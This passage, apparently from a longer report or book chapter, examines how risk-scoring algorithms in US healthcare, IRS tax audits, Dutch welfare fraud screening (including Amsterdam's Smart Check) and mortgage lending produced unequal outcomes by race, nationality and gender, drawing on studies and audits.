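Researchers have since found lower spending on Black patients in much larger populations. In *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization Among Black and White Medicaid Enrollees*, Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022) studied nearly two million people in three states who had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After adjusting for age, sex, postcode, diagnoses and reason for eligibility, they found that annual spending on Black adults was $413 lower than on White adults, and still $317 lower after also adjusting for where patients usually got their care. Black adults made fewer primary care visits and more emergency visits. Medicaid charges patients little or nothing, so being unable to afford treatment is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

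This gap is smaller than the $1,144 at the hospital, and the cost predictions also followed a different pattern. Wallace and colleagues predicted each person's spending from their age, sex, diagnoses and eligibility category. At almost every level of predicted spending, actual spending was lower for Black enrollees. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) found a similar pattern among 4.4 million people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Its baseline model, which approximated the one the government uses to set payments to private insurers, predicted $691 a year more for Black beneficiaries than Medicare actually spent on them.

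At the hospital, by contrast, Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs. A likely explanation is that the commercial score used past costs as an input and the other two models did not. A model given only diagnoses and basic characteristics predicts much the same cost for two people with the same illnesses, even if one of them usually gets less care. Adding last year's costs lowers the prediction for the person who gets less care. This makes the cost predictions more accurate but makes the score a worse guide to illness.

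Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that leaving out a feature can make a cost-trained model better at predicting need. This holds, under some conditions, when the feature is associated with higher costs but not with greater need among people who are alike in every other feature. They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future costs, one using all the available data and the other using only patients' current health, without past costs or demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the simpler model would have enrolled more people who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect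 of past costs, because the fuller model also included race, sex and age.

*Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) supports the same conclusion. Rode and Leida tested two cost-predicting models that their firm, Milliman, sells for use with Medicare patients. Neither model uses past costs. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores on one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients of similar ages had 21.7. The other model showed no gap either.

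Milliman had an interest in this result, and the test was easier to pass than the one at the hospital. Black and White patients in the age-matched sample had almost the same number of recorded conditions overall, 9.4 and 9.3, whereas Black patients at the hospital had far more than White patients. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that their analysis could not capture undiagnosed illnesses. Still, a cost target does not always produce a large bias against Black patients. The size of the bias depends on how unequal spending is and on whether the inputs let the model learn that inequality. A hospital that has to keep its cost model could try removing past costs from the inputs, which would be cheaper than collecting data for a new target.

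### What the manufacturer, regulators and health systems did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured people and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training procedure but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The fix needed no fairness constraint, so it avoided the usual objections to limiting differences between groups.

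When the paper appeared, this was still an experiment. The researchers were working with the company without pay and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. They also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study. In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

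New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day the paper appeared in *Science*. They told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. They objected to the algorithm's reliance on past spending, which they said favoured White patients who had had better access to care.

Federal action was broader and slower. In 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias With Use of Health Care Algorithms*. The hospital's score never used race, so that request did not quite fit the problem there. In early 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told private Medicare insurers to make sure, before using an algorithm,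 that it would not perpetuate, worsen or introduce bias, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. An insurer could have approved the hospital's score if it checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs for each race, so the instruction helps only if insurers also compare scores with patients' health.

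Researchers have developed tools to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes one, AEquity. Its developers tested it on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. They report that it could identify the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

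*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) addresses the harder case in which nobody can observe the true target. It proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for the target better than it predicts something it should not be measuring, such as race. In a university admissions example, a model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. Testing for race might not have exposed the problem with the hospital's score, because the average was nearly the same for Black patients (52nd percentile) and White patients (50th). An auditor would have had to suspect cost and test whether the score predicted spending better than it predicted illness.

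Ranking patients by expected cost was still common when Coots and colleagues reviewed the field, but some health systems predict other outcomes. UC Davis Health in California built a model to predict which patients would be hospitalised or visit an emergency department in the next 12 months. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) audited the model on 114,311 patients. They concluded that it underpredicted these events for several minority groups relative to White patients, although one passage in their results describes its calibration for Black and Hispanic patients as slightly better.

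At the cut-off the health system used, the model nevertheless flagged 51% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 39% of the White patients who did. Both findings can hold because Black patients had such stays more often (8.9%, compared with 4.4% of White patients), so many could score above the cut-off even if their scores were somewhat too low. The health system kept the cut-off, trained its outreach staff and had them call patients at different times. It did not reconsider the target, which it had fixed in advance because it wanted to reduce unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits.

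## Flagging taxpayers and welfare claimants as high-risk

Tax and welfare agencies use risk scores to decide whom to investigate, so a biased model harms a group by selecting its members too often. In a hospital, by contrast, a high risk score can bring a patient extra care. Agencies have limited staff and usually try to recover as much money, or waste as few investigations, as possible.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, works this way with people who claim tax credits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). A program called the Dependent Database compares each return with outside records, such as child custody orders and births, and flags returns that may break the rules. A scoring model then ranks the flagged returns by risk, and the IRS audits them starting with the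 highest-risk. It conducts these audits by mail and usually freezes the disputed part of the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS keeps that money.

### Records of who was checked and caught

To build a risk model, an agency needs examples of people who broke the rules. The obvious source is earlier investigations, but these cover only the people officials chose to investigate. This is the selective labels problem again, and it can make a model overestimate or underestimate risk.

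Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups have broken the rules. Officials check 100 people at random in group A and 300 in group B, and catch 5 in group A and 15 in group B. If the developers treat everyone who wasn't checked as honest, the model will learn that group B is three times as risky. If they train it only on the people officials checked, it will learn the correct figure of 5% for both groups.

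Officials rarely choose at random, however. If they investigate people in group B on weaker suspicions, fewer of those checks will find anything, and a model trained on the checks will underestimate the group's risk. If they judge the same paperwork more harshly when it comes from group B, the model will overestimate it. The records alone don't show which of these has happened. (Police forces that predict crime from past arrests have the same difficulty.)

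Audit records may also count something other than rule-breaking. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency disallows the claim and records the audit as having led to a change, just as if it had found an error. According to GAO, 25% to 36% of audits from the Dependent Database in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. An agency that plans its audits around past "changes" may therefore end up looking for people who don't answer letters. IRS officials told GAO that few non-respondents seem to be eligible for the credit, and that counting them overstates rule-breaking by about as much for Black taxpayers as for others.

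Random checks avoid the selection problem. The IRS audits a random sample of 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. These made up only about 2% of its audits for 2014, but they allowed researchers to work out why its other audits were so unevenly distributed.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The research team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the team estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood.

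The method starts from the share of the population that is Black, about 12%, and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common, and an address in that neighbourhood four times as common. The odds of 12 to 88 are then multiplied by 2 × 3 × 4, or 24, which gives a probability of about 77% that the taxpayer is Black. This assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group. That is not quite true, but the results were similar when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

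They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, which blurs the two groups together and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line through the audit rates at each probability of being Black and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap, because people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods were audited more than others of the same race. The researchers confirmed the direction of both errors using about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina's voter rolls, where voters can state their race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

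On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The higher estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. The pattern was similar in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits EITC claimants far more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' preferred calculation. Around 70% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, although other calculations put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to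 be audited. The difference was greatest among unmarried men who claimed dependants, at more than four percentage points.

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underpaid tax, so larger debts don't explain the gap. They also rule out disparate treatment as the cause, because software that does not use race selects most of the claimants who are audited.

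### What the tax agency looks for

The researchers suspected that the disparity came from the Dependent Database's objective. The system looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, which is only one way of underpaying tax. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took the EITC claimants from the random audits, whose true errors were known, and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the IRS's actual audit rate. Some simulations ranked people by their true errors, as if the agency had perfect knowledge, and others ranked them by a model's predictions.

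| Simulated objective | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underpayment found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most underpaid tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Most underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

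The IRS actually audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, close to the rates in the last row. If the IRS had looked for the most underpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others and found more money.

The results differ because the two objectives pick up different mistakes. Audits found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. The researchers suggest that family structure is part of the reason, since someone who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child often can't claim that child. These mistakes lead to large overclaims, but the credit was capped at $6,143 in 2014, while there is no limit to how much income a person can hide. The largest underpayments came from people with substantial business income who reported so little of it that they seemed to qualify for the credit,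 and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

Prediction widened the gap further. With perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap in audit rates would be 1.08 percentage points, reflecting a real difference in overclaims. With predictions, it was 1.75 points, about 60% larger. Missing data may be one cause. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's name was missing for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% on other claimants' returns. When the researchers removed six features that were unevenly distributed by race, the model found about as much overclaimed credit with a much smaller gap. When the target was total underpaid tax, the gap ran in the opposite direction, and prediction widened that gap too, as the table shows.

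The IRS had practical reasons to concentrate on credits. The researchers estimate from staff's logged time and pay that auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns. Officials also told GAO that the credit has a high rate of improper payments, and that EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them. Targeting total underpaid tax rather than credit overclaims, at the same audit rate, would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, according to Elzayn and colleagues, but in the short run the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors.

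*Return on investment* can be defined in several ways, and a budget-conscious agency may favour cheap audits when it should favour valuable ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of how IRS audit models treat people on different incomes, warns that focusing narrowly on return on investment can seriously undermine fairness between rich and poor.

### Avoiding fruitless audits

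Another possible objective is to minimise the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the return. GAO reports that this is the IRS's main measure of the Dependent Database's performance. The IRS regards a low rate as both fair and efficient because it means few honest taxpayers are audited.

Minimising the no-change rate, the share of audits that find no error, favours near-certain errors over large ones. A return with a 90% chance of a $500 error ranks above one with a 50% chance of a $20,000 error, although the average expected error is only $450 for the first and $10,000 for the second. In the 2023 version of their paper, Elzayn and colleagues said that minimising this rate tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. In the 2024 version, the effect depended on what counted as an error. They compared models that predicted whether an audit would find an error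 of at least $100 with models that predicted the dollar amount. Predicting whether there was an error raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when any underpaid tax counted, but lowered it when only overclaimed credits counted.

Targeting credits therefore clearly widens the gap, while the effect of avoiding fruitless audits depends on which errors the agency counts. The simulations leave out the IRS's practice of recording a change when a taxpayer doesn't respond to an audit. That practice makes it hard to know what the IRS's no-change rate measures, and GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without those cases. GAO also found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and dated from 2001.

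In a September 2023 letter to Congress, the IRS said its own work had validated the study's general findings (IRS, 2023). Its main division for EITC audits then cut the number it started from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Fewer audits affect fewer people, but if the IRS kept choosing claimants in the same way, Black claimants would still be more likely than others to be audited, by about the same ratio.

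The agency also introduced a new scoring model and began work on two machine learning pilots, one of which looks for false business expenses. TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. GAO's website still lists all six of its recommendations as open, though the latest updates from the IRS there date from January 2025. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and has not assessed the risks of some of them.

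### Childcare benefits and Rotterdam's welfare score

The best-known failures in welfare have been in the Netherlands, where the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, so the model used nationality directly rather than through a proxy.

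Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The figure counts the people officials accused, so it doesn't measure how often the model was wrong.

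Rotterdam scored people who were already on welfare. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) lists age, sex, marital status and aspects of behaviour among the score's inputs. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the Dutch outlet Follow the Money obtained the algorithm's outline from the city, which accidentally sent them the training data too. They found that the score was biased against women, parents, people whose first language was not Dutch, and other vulnerable groups.

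A high score could lead to an investigation into a person's benefits. The city eventually suspended the system. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run any code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications and select those to investigate. Caseworkers had been doing this screening. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a higher share of those it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

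The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings are relatively easy to inspect. The model gave each application a score and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

But the training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city also admitted that the label left staff some room for interpretation.

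In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Its experts re-examined the ones the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse later published the results for the original model by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
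| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model appeared to be biased against non-Dutch applicants, and by the last, against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second measure across groups because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

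The city also tested its caseworkers for the same bias, another step agencies rarely take. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals, even though it had been trained on decisions by city staff.

To correct the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved one, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and suspicion, so features that stood in for nationality became less useful for the model's predictions.

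In tests, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal testing found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men was unchanged, and the difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Full-time parents who needed no investigation had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap also widened after the correction. The city hadn't checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody would easily notice.

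### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the ones that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse convincingly attributes the extra flags to the model's training data, in which most cases were suspicious. This made the cut-off too low for ordinary applicants, few of whom were suspicious, and raising it would have fixed the problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may partly be chance, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and counting only the mistakes leaves small numbers. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. Because of privacy law,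 Lighthouse had to rely on totals calculated by the city, which could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures. Whatever the cause, the model had passed its fairness test but was not fair when the city used it.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

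Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers instead of the model, though its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that going back was also a decision, because the old process had its own biases.

### Should agencies profile people at all?

In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), Amnesty International argues that governments should stop using risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. Amnesty objects that the models single people out for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done, and that governments train them on administrative records that were collected for other purposes and reflect past discrimination. It also contends that nobody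 can reliably measure the risk of fraud, and that there is very little published evidence that profiling works. It doubts that technical corrections can solve these problems, and rejects the idea that random samples provide a sound basis for risk profiles.

Amnesty International argues that even perfect data would not help if the objective itself directs scrutiny at marginalised people. The tax study supports this, since even with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the IRS would have audited Black claimants nearly twice as often as others. But a different objective reversed the gap, which weakens Amnesty's broader claim that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, at least if that means it must burden disadvantaged groups more. Smart Check supports Amnesty's claim more strongly. The city spent years on the problem, consulted outside experts and tested for bias, but its model was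 still neither fairer nor clearly more effective than its staff.

The agencies reply that they have to choose whom to check somehow. The Municipality of Amsterdam argued in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, that the model would treat most groups more equally than staff did and would subject fewer people to needless investigations. Those claims came from tests before the pilot, and the pilot contradicted them. Still, the caseworkers were biased, and the city had done nothing systematic to correct it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials.

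Checking people at random would give every group the same chance of an investigation, but it would burden far more honest people for each case it found. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates that advised Amsterdam, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, 100 random checks would catch about three frauds and investigate 97 other people, some of whom might have made honest mistakes. Until 2007, the city treated applicants equally by visiting all of them at home.

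The council used the same 3% to argue against Smart Check. It said that with so little fraud to find, the algorithm was disproportionate and the city should drop it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the old process also discriminates, and says the council had always said so.

Checking a small random sample of people alongside ordinary investigations seems the most useful compromise. Some of these checks will find nothing wrong, and even the IRS's line-by-line audits miss some hidden income. But the sample lets an agency estimate how common errors are in each group and test a model on people nobody had reason to suspect. Without it, neither the agency nor its critics can tell whether a group appears in the records more often because it breaks the rules more or because officials check it more. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several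 times.

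## Lending decisions that maximise profit

Lenders are less likely than hospitals or tax agencies to predict a poor substitute for what they want to know, because a default costs them money directly. Their decisions can still be unequal, and economists have studied three causes. A flexible model may infer a borrower's race from other features. Thin credit files, which hold few loans or few years of history, make predictions less accurate for some groups. A lender can also raise its profit by charging more to people who don't compare offers, even if they are no riskier than other borrowers.

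The hypothetical bank described earlier earned the same amount on every repaid loan and only chose whom to lend to. Many lenders also set an interest rate for each borrower. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on a one-year loan and recovers nothing after a default. If *p* is the probability of default and *r* is the interest rate, it needs

(1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) = 1.08

This gives a rate of 13.7% for a borrower with a 5% risk of default, 20% for one with a 10% risk and 27.1% for one with a 15% risk. When a lender sets prices by risk in this way, misjudging a borrower's risk leads to the wrong price and sometimes to the wrong lending decision too.

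### Flexible models and inferred race

Older credit models are fairly rigid. In a simple one, a higher value of a feature such as income always moves the predicted risk in the same direction. Machine learning models can fit curved relationships and pick up combinations of features. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictably Unequal?* that this could hurt a group in two ways, which they call flexibility and triangulation.

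An invented example shows how the two differ. Two equally large groups apply for mortgages, and the lender knows only how much each applicant's income changed in the past year. In group A, 80% had a stable income, 10% a sharp fall and 10% a sharp rise. In group B, 40% had a stable income, 30% a sharp fall and 30% a sharp rise. Suppose that people with stable incomes have a 5% risk of default and everyone else has a 15% risk. A model that can only fit a straight line finds no trend, so it predicts the average risk of 9% for every applicant. A flexible model finds the true pattern, and the average prediction falls to 7% in group A and rises to 11% in group B. This change is due to the model's flexibility. Group membership has no effect on default here, and group B's predicted risk rises because more of its members have unstable incomes.

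Now suppose that income changes have no effect on default, but 5% of group A and 15% of group B default for some other reason. The straight-line model predicts the average risk of 10% for everyone. The flexible model predicts a risk of 12.5% for people with unstable incomes, because three-quarters of them belong to group B, and 8.3% for everyone else. This is triangulation, in which the model uses income changes as a proxy for group membership. A member of group A with an unstable income has a predicted risk two and a half times the true one.

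Both mechanisms move predictions against group B, so a lender could not tell them apart from the average predictions alone. Fuster and colleagues studied both mechanisms in 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013, linking each borrower's race, ethnicity and income to their credit score, loan terms and repayments. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared the predictions of logistic regression, the traditional method, with those of machine learning methods such as the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

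The Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, a short account by the researchers, reports that about 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning than under the traditional model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The benefits therefore went disproportionately to groups that already paid lower rates. But the researchers also expect machine learning to help disadvantaged groups by letting some people get mortgages they could not get before.

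To see how much of the improvement came from race, Fuster and colleagues added race to the traditional model, then switched to machine learning with race still included. Race accounted for between 2% and 8% of the total gain in accuracy, depending on the measure, and machine learning accounted for the rest. The exact shares depend on the order of the two steps, but the researchers report that the broad conclusion holds in either order.

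They conclude that flexibility caused most of the unequal effects. The percentages support this only indirectly, because they break down a gain in accuracy, not the gap between groups. Still, if giving the model a borrower's race adds so little, inferring it from other features is unlikely to add much more. If a regulator removed every proxy for race from these models, most of the unequal effect would probably remain. The comparison also uses a hypothetical lender and data only on people who had already got a mortgage.

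### Thin credit files

A better model cannot make up for missing information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They combined anonymised credit reports on 50 million Americans with property records, marketing data on people's backgrounds and information about lenders.

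The selective labels problem arises here too, because someone whose mortgage application fails has no mortgage to default on. Blattner and Nelson instead used these applicants' defaults on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, defaults on other loans were closely correlated with defaults on the mortgage.

The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, as measured by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. It also explained 16% to 18% less of the variation in defaults for these applicants.

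One explanation for the accuracy gap is that the developers fitted a single model mainly to the majority and the law stopped them from adjusting it for race. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group, and by giving some groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of features from the credit reports.

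The contents of the reports mattered more. Roughly half of the gap came from differences in how many loans people had, how long their credit history was, whether they had defaulted before, and how many types of credit they had used. The rest was mostly among people with no past defaults. It may come from differences in how lenders report defaults, or from some groups' defaults being harder to predict whatever data is used.

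A group with less accurate credit scores can have a lower approval rate even if it is just as creditworthy as others. Suppose creditworthiness follows the same bell curve in two groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and a score measures it with random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. Like the employer in Phelps's account, a careful lender adjusts each applicant's score towards the average, and adjusts it more when scores are noisier. The resulting estimate is 80% as far from the average as the score in the first group, and 45% as far in the second. If the lender approves people whose estimated creditworthiness is at least half a standard deviation above average, it approves 29% of the first group and 23% of the second.

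A more lenient lender would produce the opposite gap. With the limit half a standard deviation below average, it would approve 71% of the group with accurate scores and 77% of the group with noisy scores, because it has too little evidence to turn down many people in the noisy group. Noise leads to more mistakes about who will repay, but it can raise or lower a group's approval rate.

The errors in this example differ by a factor of 2.2, Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority and other mortgage applicants. They used an economic model of a lender and relied on the fact that American banks lend more just before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, in which regulators assess how well banks serve their local communities. The extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. The more often they default compared with the bank's average borrower,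 the more the bank must have known about applicants' risk. If they default no more often, the bank's screening gives it no information about risk.

With this model, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders were refusing even though lending to them made economic sense. The estimate holds each group's underlying risk fixed, leaves out interest rates and competition between lenders, and assumes that lenders know how reliable each group's scores are, so it is best read as a measure of how much information matters rather than as a forecast. Even so, the result points to giving people with little credit history more ways to show that they repay their debts, rather than to better modelling.

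### Charging people who do not shop around

A lender can also discriminate profitably while judging risk correctly. Suppose a lender's funding costs 5% and it has two equally risky borrowers. One compares offers, and has a 60% chance of accepting a loan at 6% and a 20% chance at 6.5%. The other rarely looks elsewhere, and has a 90% chance of accepting at 6% and an 85% chance at 6.5%.

The lender's expected margin on the careful shopper is 0.6 percentage points at the lower rate (0.6 × 1) and 0.3 at the higher one (0.2 × 1.5). On the other borrower, it is 0.9 points at the lower rate and about 1.3 at the higher one. To maximise profit, the lender charges the careful shopper 6% and the other borrower 6.5%. If one group has more people who don't shop around, perhaps because fewer lenders compete in their neighbourhoods, that group pays more on average for the same risk.

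To detect this in practice, a researcher has to rule out risk as the reason for a price difference. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) does this by studying American mortgages for which the lender doesn't bear the credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages against default for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio pay different rates on these mortgages, the difference comes from the lender's pricing.

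*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises an earlier version of the study. Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on home purchase loans and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 0.079 points comes to about $237 in the first year. The researchers estimated the total cost at $765 million a year.

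Online lenders that used algorithms also charged minority borrowers more, but the gap on home purchases was 0.053 points. The researchers estimated that these lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. They suggested that both kinds of lender charged more where competition was weak, or to borrowers they identified as unlikely to shop around.

Face-to-face and algorithmic lenders differed more in their refusals than in their pricing. Face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. A lender gains nothing by turning away a borrower whose default someone else will cover, so the researchers attributed the extra rejections to bias among loan officers. They estimated that 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applicants were rejected for this reason from 2009 to 2015. This fits Becker's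 account, in which people give up money to act on their prejudice. A system built only to make money had no reason to refuse these applicants, but could profit by overcharging them.

The version published in 2022 weakens the case that algorithms discriminate less on price. Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders' racial gaps in interest rates were similar to other lenders' on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency: those issued from 2009 to 2015, and refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. The claim that algorithmic lenders discriminate 40% less should therefore no longer be quoted as a general result. The revision also lowered the estimated cost to minority borrowers to just over $450 million a year. It still found that minority borrowers pay more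 for the same risk, and the extra charge was largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

### Testing for discrimination by comparing profits

Without a guarantee, researchers need another way to separate price from risk, and the obvious one is to compare default rates. If accepted borrowers from one group default more often, the lender may seem to have held that group to a lower standard.

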